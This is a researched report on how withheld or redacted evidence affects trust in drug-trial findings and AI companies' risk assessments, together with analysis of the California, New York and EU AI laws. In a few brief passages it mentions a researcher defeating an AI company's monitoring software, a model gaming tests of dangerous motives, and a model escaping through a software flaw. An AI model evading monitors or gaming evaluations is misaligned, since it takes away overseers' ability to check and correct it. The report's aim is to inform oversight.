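Governments spent heavily on Tamiflu, an influenza drug from the Swiss company Roche, to prepare for a pandemic. Britain alone spent £424 million on its stockpile. Kaiser, Wat and colleagues (2003) made an important part of the case for the drug in *Impact of Oseltamivir Treatment on Influenza-Related Lower Respiratory Tract Complications and Hospitalizations*. They pooled ten Roche trials and reported that the drug cut hospital admissions among infected patients by 59%, from 1.7% to 0.7%. Only two of the ten trials had appeared in full in journals.

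In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on this paper without seeing the trials behind it. Cochrane's reviewers asked Roche for the full study reports and received them in 2013, after a long public campaign.

Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza*, used these reports and ignored the journal articles. Across 20 trials of Tamiflu, they found that it shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from about 7 days to 6.3, but found no significant effect on hospital admissions. The drug seemed to reduce pneumonia, but not in the trials that used a detailed form to diagnose it. It caused nausea in about one extra patient in 28 and vomiting in about one in 22.

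Researchers still disagreed after the full reports became available. Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015), in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, analysed individual patient data from nine trials, with indirect funding from Roche. Among infected patients, 0.6% of those on the drug went to hospital, compared with 1.7% on placebo. Jefferson's team counted everyone who received treatment, because the drug may lower the antibody levels that doctors used to confirm infection, which could make a comparison of infected patients unfair. Dobson's team thought including patients without influenza would hide a real benefit.

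Opening the files therefore weakened the case for a large benefit but did not prove that Tamiflu had none. It also let outsiders see that the answer depended on which method was used. The FDA, which had the company's data all along, had been cautious from the start. Its approved label stated that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications.

#### Antidepressants

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) made a more systematic comparison in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. Companies must register with the FDA any trial they want to use in an application. Turner's team found the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, covering 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each trial.

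| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Someone who read only the journals would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. According to the FDA, the true share was 51%.

The researchers also compared the drugs' benefit over placebo, measured in standard deviations of patients' scores. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data on all the trials, 0.37 in the FDA's data on the published trials alone, and 0.41 in the journals. Leaving trials unpublished therefore accounts for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, and the way the journal articles presented the published trials accounts for about 0.04.

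Each drug still did better than placebo in the FDA's data, but the published articles overstated the benefit. That overstatement matters to a patient weighing a modest benefit against side effects. Turner's team could not tell whether companies, researchers or journal editors were responsible for the missing articles.

#### Rejection letters

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a *complete response letter* explaining why. For many years it kept most of these letters confidential, and the public learned about them from the companies. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors*, Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015) compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases.

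The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters. The letters contained 687 statements about problems with the applications, and the press releases matched only 93 of them, or 14%. In 32 letters the FDA asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, and the companies mentioned this in 19 cases. In seven letters the FDA reported a higher death rate among patients taking the drug, and only one of the companies told the public about it.

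Six companies left the deaths out of their press releases. The short length of a press release doesn't explain that omission, though it would explain leaving out some of the technical complaints.

The FDA changed its practice in 2025. In July it published more than 200 letters about drugs it later approved. In September it added 89 more about applications that were still pending or had been withdrawn, and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. The second batch is probably more useful, because the companies in the first had already fixed the problems well enough to win approval. The FDA still redacts trade secrets and other confidential commercial information, but if a company leaves deaths out of its press release, readers can now expect to find them in the letter.

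### Redaction and never publishing

In all three cases, most of the harm came from documents or trials that the public never saw, or from misleading summaries of them. The missing antidepressant trials left no black bars to show readers that 22 unfavourable results existed. The suspension of Policy 0070 also kept whole documents from the public. The European agency stopped most publication in December 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it for most new drugs only in September 2023. Fernández López (2024), in *Clinical Data Publication (Policy 0070)*, counted a backlog of more than 1,800 applications, a far greater loss than the 134 pages redacted in the first year.

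There is less evidence about the harm from redaction itself. In *Redactions in protocols for drug trials*, Marquardsen, Ogden and Gøtzsche (2018) examined 17 redacted protocols requested from Danish ethics committees. Companies had redacted most heavily in the sections where published trials are known to be least trustworthy, including data analysis, side effects and the definition of outcomes. The researchers found no legitimate reason for the redactions. They had not read the hidden text, so they could not say whether it would have changed anyone's view of a drug, but the pattern is worrying. The European agency refuses to let companies redact most of these subjects in study reports.

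Redaction can therefore do damage when nobody with authority checks it. In comments that the European Medicines Agency published, Tom Jefferson, who led the Tamiflu review, welcomed Policy 0070 on the condition that redactions were "kept to a bare minimum".

### The industry's case for confidentiality

Drug companies spend large sums on trials before they know whether a drug works, and they recover the money only if competitors cannot easily copy the results. Policy 0070 lets companies black out some information for this reason. For example, a company might run a small side analysis in one trial to look for new uses of its drug. Publishing that analysis could show competitors where to look and prevent the company from getting a patent, because the idea would no longer be new.

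Competitors read the published reports. In the agency's 2017 survey of people using its website, 62% of the 131 respondents had ties to the drug industry, and some said they were there to find out what competitors were doing. The terms of use forbid using the reports to get another drug approved anywhere in the world, but the agency accepts no responsibility for enforcing them, so a company would have to discover the misuse and sue.

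This is a good reason to protect particular passages, but not to hide whole reports. When the agency made companies explain how disclosing each passage would harm them, they failed about three times out of four. The agency also sees a benefit in some of what competitors learn, since a company that knows why an earlier drug failed may avoid repeating the trial on new patients.

It is harder to tell whether publication discourages investment. Companies have continued to apply for approval in Europe, but the market there is so large that they might do so even if publication harmed them considerably.

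The industry association EFPIA suggested that the agency review commercial redactions only when someone requested the document. This would save work on reports that nobody requests. But readers would start with all the redactions that companies had proposed, including the three-quarters that the agency would have rejected, and would have to join a queue of requests to get any removed.

Companies also worry that outsiders will misread the data, and the agency admits that it cannot guarantee the quality of other people's analyses. In the Tamiflu dispute, competent researchers reached different conclusions from much the same trials. But the dispute also shows why this is a poor reason for secrecy, because other experts could examine both analyses and work out where they diverged.

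A company can also avoid redaction by leaving confidential information out of its study reports, as an official from the drug company Janssen advises in Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy*. The omission then leaves no blacked-out text on the page and no entry in the table where companies justify their redactions. This may be harmless if the information is a supplier's price. It would be more serious if companies began to leave out awkward findings, although a regulator can ask for anything it needs to evaluate the drug.

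### What the regulator's power adds

The European agency has the complete file before it discusses redactions, so it can compare the public version with the original. In the first year, this check showed that the final versions companies submitted for 19 of the 54 applications were unfit for publication. Some companies had removed pages they should have kept, and others had not carried out the agency's decisions on commercial redactions. An outside reader could not have noticed most of these errors.

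The agency also does not depend on a company's goodwill. If it rejects a redaction, the company cannot respond by withholding its next trial, because it needs the agency's approval to sell the drug. METR, by contrast, had to consider whether it would lose future access by objecting to Anthropic's redactions. Most countries have no AI regulator with powers comparable to the drug agency's.

Even with these powers, the regulator can overlook a problem in a file of many thousands of pages, and publication gives outsiders a chance to find it. That is one reason the policy covers drugs the agency rejected as well as those it approved. It also covers withdrawn applications, so a company that expects a bad result can't keep its trials secret by pulling out. A company could have done that in METR's four-company pilot.

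## What a reader can infer when evidence is withheld

How far readers can trust a finding when some of its evidence is withheld depends on who decided what to remove and who else could see the full text. These arrangements vary widely between AI, intelligence and medicine.

| Case | Who wrote the finding | Who decided the removals | Were gaps marked? | Did an authority hold the full version? | Was there an appeal? | Did the evidence come out later? |
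|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports, 2025–26 | Anthropic, with METR reviewing | Anthropic | Yes | None known | No | Only fragments |
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | METR | OpenAI | Listed in a forum comment | None known | No | No |
| METR's four-company report, 2026 | METR | Each company, for its own facts | Only those METR thought important | None known | No | No |
| METR on research speed at Anthropic, 2026 | METR | Anthropic | Described in a table | None known | No | No |
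| Iraq white paper, 2002 | Intelligence agencies | The same agencies | No | Yes, Congress | No, though a senator obtained some releases | Partly, mostly in 2003–04 |
| Russia assessment, 2017 | Intelligence agencies | The same agencies | By a general notice | Yes, Congress | No | Partly, by 2025 |
| Memoirs by former officials | The author | The author's old agency | In a few books | Yes, the agency | Yes | In a few cases |
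| Senate report on CIA interrogation, 2014 | A Senate committee | The CIA and the White House | Yes | Yes, the committee | Only negotiation | Partly |
| EU drug trial reports | The drug company | The regulator, for commercial removals | Yes | Yes, the regulator | Yes, to a court | Most was public from the start |
| Tamiflu trials | Researchers pooling Roche's trials | Roche | No | Yes, regulators | No | Yes, in 2013 |

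In the older cases, somebody with official power had the complete text, and much of what the public eventually learned came through them. No public authority is known to hold the private version of any of the AI assessments, so readers have to decide what to believe with little prospect of checking later.

### How much a favourable finding loses

This example uses invented numbers to show how redaction can affect a reassuring report. Suppose assessors examine 1,000 AI companies, 200 of which pose a high risk. The assessors are honest but make mistakes. They report "low" for 90% of the low-risk companies and 20% of the high-risk ones.

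That produces 720 correct "low" reports and 40 mistaken ones. Someone who reads a "low" report can therefore work out the chance that the company is dangerous anyway:

$$\frac{40}{40+720} = 5.3\%$$

The report has cut the reader's estimate from 20% to about 5%, which is a large effect for one word.

The assessors also write 240 unfavourable reports, 160 about high-risk companies and 80 about low-risk ones. Now suppose that redaction makes 30% of these read as "low". Nobody has to reverse a conclusion for this to happen. It is enough to delete the doubts and exceptions that made a report worrying. Another 48 high-risk companies and 24 low-risk ones then appear to have favourable reports, and the calculation becomes:

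$$\frac{40+48}{(40+48)+(720+24)} = \frac{88}{832} = 10.6\%$$

A "low" report is still evidence that a company is low-risk, but it is now twice as likely to be wrong. Unfavourable reports are as reliable as before. Two-thirds of them concerned companies that really were dangerous, both before redaction (160 of 240) and after it (112 of 168). Redaction also harms low-risk companies, because readers now have less reason to believe the favourable reports those companies earned.

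The 30% figure is the least certain number in this estimate, and it should be smaller when the assessor controls the conclusions, as METR did in November 2026. If it is 10%, a "low" report leaves a 7.1% chance of high risk. If it is 100%, every report reads "low" and the reader's estimate returns to 20%.

Marking redactions helps readers judge how far to trust a "low" report. Suppose companies also make harmless redactions in half of the 760 reports that were favourable to begin with. If readers can see which reports are redacted, they can infer a 5.3% chance of high risk from an unredacted "low" report and a 15% chance (68 in 452) from a redacted one. If they can't, they have to use the average, 10.6%, for both.

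The calculation also assumes that the assessor's methods work well, and nobody knows the true error rates for AI risk assessments. If assessors missed 60% of high-risk companies instead of 20%, a report of "low" risk would leave a 14.3% chance of high risk even with no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk at Anthropic. Weak methods may be a bigger concern for readers of their review than redaction.

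### What a veto does

A company with a veto can block an unfavourable report instead of editing it. Suppose companies block the 72 reports that redaction would have disguised. The published "low" reports are then the original 760, of which 40 are mistaken, so a favourable report is as reliable as before and leaves a 5.3% chance of high risk. Of the 72 companies with no report, 48 are high risk, so a missing report is as strong a warning as a published unfavourable one.

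Readers can infer risk from a missing report only if they know that an assessment took place. If we add 1,000 unassessed companies to the example, with the same 20% rate of high risk, then 1,072 companies have no published report and 248 of them are high risk. A company without a report then has a 23% chance of being high risk, so one that vetoes its report looks hardly worse than one that never commissioned any.

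Companies may also veto favourable reports for ordinary business reasons. If they block 5% of favourable reports, readers who know about every assessment should infer about a 45% chance that the risk is high when a report is missing. That's still alarming, but an innocent explanation is now more likely than not.

The threat of a veto can also affect a published report. An assessor who softens a criticism to avoid a veto withholds information just as a redaction would, but leaves no visible gap. Anthropic had a veto over the October 2026 review of its misalignment section, but Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that they had kept all their conclusions, so readers can give the review nearly full weight. The reviewers expected later work to have different terms, so readers would need the same assurance again for that work.

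### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that if a seller could prove a product was good but stays silent, buyers should assume the worst. Grossman was writing about warranties and product quality, and Milgrom about good and bad news more broadly.

Suppose five AI companies have each measured the chance that their models pose a high risk, and the results are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Each company can publish its result or withhold it, but it can't lie, and readers know that all five have a result.

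1. If nobody publishes, readers assume the average, 30%. The companies at 10% and 20% look worse than they are, so they publish.
2. The three silent companies now average 40%, so the company at 30% publishes too.
3. The last two average 45%, so the company at 40% publishes.
4. Only the company at 50% is still silent, and readers can work out its result.

In what economists call *unravelling*, companies disclose without being legally required to, because each wants to avoid being mistaken for those with worse results. If this happened in practice, redaction would hardly matter, since readers would assume that every redaction hid something bad and companies would publish everything else.

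Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that unravelling stops early when disclosure harms the company that discloses. Suppose competitors can learn from the evidence, and this hurts a company as much as if readers overestimated its risk by 12 percentage points. The company at 10% still publishes. The company at 20% does too, because readers would otherwise estimate its risk at 35%, the average of the four companies left. The remaining three average 40%, so publishing would lower readers' estimate for the company at 30% by only 10 points, which is less than the 12-point harm. It therefore stays silent, and readers can't tell it from the company at 50%.

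Ronald Dye described another obstacle in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Readers may not know whether a company has any evidence to disclose. Suppose disclosure is free, but there are five more companies that have never measured their risk, which also averages 30%. A silent company may now have nothing to publish. The companies at 40% and 50% can therefore stay silent and be taken for average members of the silent group, whose risk readers would put at about 34%.

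Verrecchia's obstacle is that disclosure can harm the company that discloses, and Anthropic cites this harm when it says that information about compute and training is too commercially sensitive to publish. Dye's obstacle is that readers may not know whether there is anything to disclose. It applies to the four-company pilot, where readers couldn't know whether a company had left, and to the unpublished antidepressant trials. METR removed Dye's obstacle from its November assessment by listing the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe. Readers know that the evidence exists, so they only have to decide whether the harm from disclosing it explains why it was withheld.

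One way to interpret withheld evidence is to look at what a company does when disclosure becomes easier. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full version of METR's assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information because the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

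The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this didn't rule out giving it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's second request is a better test than his first because confidential disclosure would avoid most of the competitive harm of publishing. The report could still leak, and Anthropic might reasonably consider that risk serious. But commercial sensitivity explains a refusal to publish the report much better than it would explain a refusal to show it to anyone in Parliament.

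A refusal would still leave readers unsure what the bad news was. In the five-company example, everyone agrees which results are good. But the finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research worries regulators and may attract investors, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to both cautious and enthusiastic investors. If the missing evidence pointed to a smaller speed-up, publishing it might calm regulators and disappoint investors. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. Given these mixed motives, that is only weak evidence that the redactions don't hide a strong case against those conclusions.

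### How readers treat silence in practice

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory game. A sender learned a secret number and chose whether to reveal it, but couldn't lie about it. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders did better when the guess was high, and receivers did better when it was accurate. If both had followed Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, senders would have revealed every number except the lowest.

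Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender stayed silent. The researchers also asked both sides what they expected. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and those who expected more trusting receivers withheld more. Senders who stayed silent were therefore acting on a fairly well-informed expectation that receivers would judge them too generously.

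Receivers made this mistake when they lacked repeated feedback. Readers of AI risk reports rarely get such feedback, because they have hardly ever seen the missing evidence afterwards. However, a laboratory game has small stakes, and a regulator who reads such reports for a living may be warier than a player who has just learned the rules. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, advises policymakers to help customers "understand the sound of silence".

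Professional investors seem to notice redactions. American companies must publish their important contracts, but they can withhold proprietary details. They used to need permission to do so from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, studied what happened in the market for a company's shares when it withheld such details.

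The *bid-ask spread* is the gap between the price at which dealers buy a share and the price at which they sell it. Part of this gap protects dealers against trading with someone who knows more than they do, and that part grew when companies redacted contracts. Shares also changed hands less often, and large trades moved prices more. These are signs that investors suspected others of knowing something they didn't.

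Verrecchia and Weber also found that companies in competitive industries redacted more, which fits the official purpose of protecting secrets from rivals. Companies making losses also redacted more, which fits a less legitimate purpose. Companies redacted less when they were issuing long-term debt, presumably because lenders wanted to see the contracts. That suggests they had some choice about how much to hide. Losses can make investors nervous without any redaction, so the missing text probably doesn't explain all of the market's reaction.

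Bao, Kim and Su tried to distinguish redactions that hide bad news from those that protect real secrets, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* They used *short interest*, the amount of money investors have bet on a share price falling. When short interest was unusually high, companies that asked to redact a contract later had worse profits and share prices, and a greater risk of a sudden crash in the following year. When it was low, companies that redacted later did better. The researchers concluded that companies redact for both reasons.

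An outsider could not have told these redactions apart by reading the contracts. The useful evidence came from people who already had independent reasons for suspicion. AI companies have few equivalents of short sellers, but a reader can still give more weight to a gap in a report when employees have complained about the same subject or an incident has exposed a weakness there.

Outside oversight also seems to affect how much companies remove. In 2019, a change under the FAST Act reduced the SEC's supervision of redacted contracts. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, found that companies then redacted more often and that insider trading became more pronounced. Insiders can't profit from trivial secrets, so at least some of the missing text probably mattered to investors. Other trends may have contributed to the changes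 after 2019, but the result fits the European experience with drug trials, where the regulator rejected about three-quarters of the commercial redactions companies proposed.

### Which claims survive redaction

A reader can also ask how easily the missing evidence could overturn a particular claim, which requires no theory of the company's motives. Existence claims are the hardest to overturn, followed by bounds, point estimates, causal claims and claims that nobody found anything.

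#### Existence claims

One sound example is enough to show that something can happen. A METR researcher defeated Anthropic's monitoring software in 2026, and withheld evidence of failed attacks would not change that. Assessors can often describe one example in enough detail to convince readers while leaving out whatever would help an attacker.

Missing context can still make the example look more or less important than it is. If someone had removed METR's caveat that the monitors did not cover the researcher's notes, the claim would still have been true, but readers would have worried more than they should. An existence claim also doesn't show how often something happens.

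#### Bounds

A *bound* is a claim that a quantity is at least, or at most, some value. METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. White's letter to the committee describes the same finding as "a majority", which is a bound because it means more than 50%. If the withheld evidence should have led METR to 65%, the 80% estimate is wrong but "a majority" is still right.

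A lower bound is usually safer to accept than an upper bound. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that its progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5. A claim like this rests on progress already observed, and finding more would only strengthen it. A change of method can still weaken it, and METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. An upper bound is harder to support because it requires that nothing important is missing. Brinsa reports that Anthropic publicly stated an upper bound, "not yet by a factor of 2", which it treated as doubtful in its own private text.

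This matters especially for risk reports, because "the risk is low" is also an upper bound. Cotra thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI, even over a period of months. A reader should therefore place the headline claim of most risk reports closer to the bottom of this ranking than its wording suggests.

#### Point estimates

A point estimate depends on every choice behind it, and hidden evidence could change any of those choices. Suppose the best estimate is that research has sped up by a factor of 2, with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 0.4. These figures are invented, though METR's own range was about this wide. There is then a 99% chance that research has sped up at all, but only a 20% chance that the true factor is between 1.9 and 2.1.

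If the withheld evidence would lower the best estimate from the headline figure of 2 to 1.7, the chance that research has sped up at all would fall only to 96%. But anyone who had used the figure of 2 to predict when the next model would arrive would be noticeably wrong. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reads METR's assessment this way and considers the central finding significant despite the wide range of estimates.

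Readers can learn a little about hidden evidence from how much it changed the views of the people who saw it. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Evidence that changes a sceptic's mind is probably stronger than evidence that confirms an existing belief. But METR also saw the public benchmark trend, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the redacted material.

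#### Causal claims

To show that AI caused Anthropic's research to speed up, one has to compare its pace with how fast it would have gone without AI, which nobody observed. The public may see that progress doubled while staff were using more AI, but hiring or more computing power for experiments could also explain the increase.

One withheld record could disprove a claim about what caused an acceleration. Suppose a redacted staffing analysis showed that new researchers had caused 60% of the acceleration. AI could then have caused at most 40%, and even the cautious claim that it caused "a majority" would be false, although the pace would still have doubled. A reader who accepts METR's estimate of the speed therefore does not yet have good grounds to accept its estimate of the cause.

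#### Claims that nobody found anything

The weight of a claim like "we found no serious flaws" depends almost entirely on how thorough the search was, which companies often want to keep private. Suppose 200 companies in 1,000 have a serious hidden flaw. A search that catches 90% of such flaws will miss 20 of them, so a company that passes has a 2.4% chance of being flawed. A search that catches only 30% will miss 140, and the chance is 15%. If the description of the search is redacted, readers cannot tell which figure applies.

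Readers cannot check the analysis behind METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck because Anthropic redacted it. Lorica reports that the finding covers the next year. Readers also cannot be sure what tests for dangerous motives in AI models show, even when companies publish the results. Cotra points out that a model may do well because its training taught it to game the tests.

Readers may also be unable to check a claim when nothing has been redacted. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, there were no specific redactions for it to comment on. But Anthropic relied heavily on evidence that it only summarised, including its internal monitoring for signs that research was accelerating. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. Readers needed to know what Anthropic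 would have counted as a sign of acceleration, and how large an acceleration its monitoring could have missed.

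## What AI laws let developers withhold

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that requires large AI developers to report on catastrophic risks from their models, but all three laws let developers withhold some of the evidence from the public. Under the two state laws, developers keep the complete documents. In the EU, a regulator receives them, but the public may see only a summary.

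### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The archived text of the act, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to developers of such models whose annual revenue is above $500 million. The act defines a *catastrophic risk* as a risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

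A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages these risks, and must follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. That summary is confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

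Developers may redact the published documents when "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the removed information for five years.

The act's grounds for redaction don't include embarrassment or ordinary commercial sensitivity. But the developer doesn't have to mark where it removed text, so one general note could arguably satisfy the act. The developer also doesn't have to disclose whether the removed text affected its conclusions.

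SB 53 doesn't give any official a right to read what a developer redacts. The state's Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but nobody in government receives it routinely. The developer can also lawfully destroy it after five years, which is a short time given that the public waited more than eight years for some of the evidence behind the 2017 assessment of Russian interference.

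The act requires only summaries of risk assessments, so developers can also withhold a great deal without redacting anything. A company that writes an 80-page assessment and publishes a one-page summary doesn't have to describe or justify what it left out, because it hasn't removed anything from a published document. The main limit is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

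The redaction rule also covers only documents that developers publish to comply with the act. METR isn't a developer, so the rule doesn't apply to reports that METR publishes itself. When Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about Anthropic's research speed, the agreement between the two organizations limited what Anthropic could cut.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's act. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm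 Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The redaction clause in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is almost identical to California's. It has the same permitted grounds, the same duty to describe and justify each redaction, and the same five-year retention period.

An earlier bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, would have required a developer to keep its unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was in use, plus five years, and to show it to the Attorney General on request. The redaction clause in the final version keeps the five-year requirement but not the Attorney General's right of access.

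New York will have somewhat more oversight than California. Developers will send confidential summaries of internal risks to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. The office can share the summaries with other government bodies. California's act lets officials share incident reports and employees' complaints with legislators and the federal government, but doesn't list these summaries among the documents they can share. New York's office can also write rules under that state's act, and might use them to ask developers for more information.

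### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. They can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories that develop the most advanced models give a full *model report* on each model's risks and safeguards to the EU AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes an imaginary developer that completes a model report before putting a model on the market and updates the report when the risks change materially. With a few exceptions, the developer repeats the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months. The public gets summaries of the framework and the model reports.

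The Code requires these summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Developers may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information, a broader category than California's "trade secrets". The Code doesn't require them to mark what they leave out. Officials who receive the full report have a legal duty to protect confidential business information, so they can't freely publish the missing parts.

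### The federal challenge to state laws

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the RAISE Act as part of a growing conflict between state and federal regulation.

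The order can't cancel a state law by itself. Unless Congress overrides these laws or a court strikes them down, developers have to comply with California's SB 53 now and with New York's act from January. SB 53 states that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. Hochul signed the final version of New York's act more than three months after the order, and in April Davis Wright Tremaine still expected the act to take effect on schedule.

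### How the laws compare

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the full version? | Only the developer, as a rule | Only the developer, as a rule | The AI Office |
| Who can overrule a redaction? | Nobody before publication; possibly a court afterwards | Nobody before publication; possibly a court afterwards | Nobody has the task of approving the public summary |
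| Must the developer mark it? | It must describe and justify it, but not necessarily where it occurs | Same as California | No |
| Must the developer state its importance? | No | No | No |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a big company, the EU's fine is much larger, since 3% of a €10 billion turnover, for example, would be €300 million. But the fine is for breaching the AI Act, and an uninformative public summary is not obviously a breach. The AI Office can therefore put strong pressure on developers to report to it, but perhaps not to report to anyone else.

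### One report measured against California's rule

Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed in March 2026, shows how a developer might follow the redaction rule. The report went further than the act, which requires only summaries. Each of its five redactions had a footnote giving a reason, which in four cases was only "intellectual property protection".

The footnotes explain why material was removed but are less clear about what kind of material it was. "Intellectual property" could refer to a training method, a computing budget or an entire experiment. A footnote reading "an estimate of training compute" would have let readers know which claims to question without revealing the estimate.

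Under SB 53, Anthropic would also have had to show that the passage METR considered commercially sensitive, but not intellectual property, was a trade secret or fell under another permitted ground. It might well have succeeded, since the legal definition of a trade secret can cover most information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. METR found the mismatch only because it had read the passage, and the act doesn't provide for anyone to do that.

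Anthropic's own promises may restrict it more than the redaction clause does. In August, Anthropic amended its scaling policy to require itself to disclose redactions. A large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, so this requirement may be legally enforceable if the policy counts as part of Anthropic's framework. The company could still drop the requirement later, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

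The act is harder to apply when the public and private versions are worded differently. In August, Anthropic's public version said "not yet by a factor of 2", which Brinsa compared with the more doubtful wording of the private version. That wording left no gap that Anthropic would need to explain. An official could try to argue that the claim was misleading, but Anthropic could reply that its best estimate really was below 2.

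### The British committee's request

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has sought withheld evidence without a law written for that purpose. On 27 November 2026, its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for METR's full assessment of the company's research speed. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne also asked for the basis of each redaction, and that the committee was willing to accept the missing material in another form. Anthropic had received METR's unredacted text on 22 October, two weeks before publication.

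In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December and gave the same commercial reason for all the redactions. This didn't answer the request for the basis of each one, so the committee can't tell whether the company had a strong reason for all of them or only for some.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) included a proposed question on whether companies should decide for themselves if their models need independent testing. The companies gave evidence on 13 October. The committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed the lack of statutory powers for access to models and the need for independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation.

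Under Standing Order No. 152 of the House of Commons, the committee can send for "persons, papers and records". Disobeying a formal order can be contempt of Parliament, but the Commons hasn't fined anyone for contempt since the seventeenth century and would struggle to enforce an order for documents held in the United States. Byrne has so far made requests but issued no order. In his second letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic may judge that refusing an elected committee twice would damage its reputation more than sharing the report would, but that gives the committee influence, not a right to the evidence.

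### The case for letting developers withhold evidence

California's legislature explained the secrecy in the act, saying that publishing incident reports, internal risk assessments or employees' complaints could endanger the public or make an incident harder to deal with. For instance, if a model escaped through a software flaw, a public report could lead attackers to the flaw before the developer had fixed it.

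Risks from internal use strengthen this argument. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out that companies use their most advanced models for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. The paper proposes a standard report for all three laws, in which some measures of insider threat would be meant mainly for regulators. A regulator should know how many employees could steal a model, but publishing that number could help a foreign intelligence service.

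Confidentiality can also make developers more candid. Anthropic might have left its doubts about the factor of 2 out of the private August report if it had expected investors and competitors to read them.

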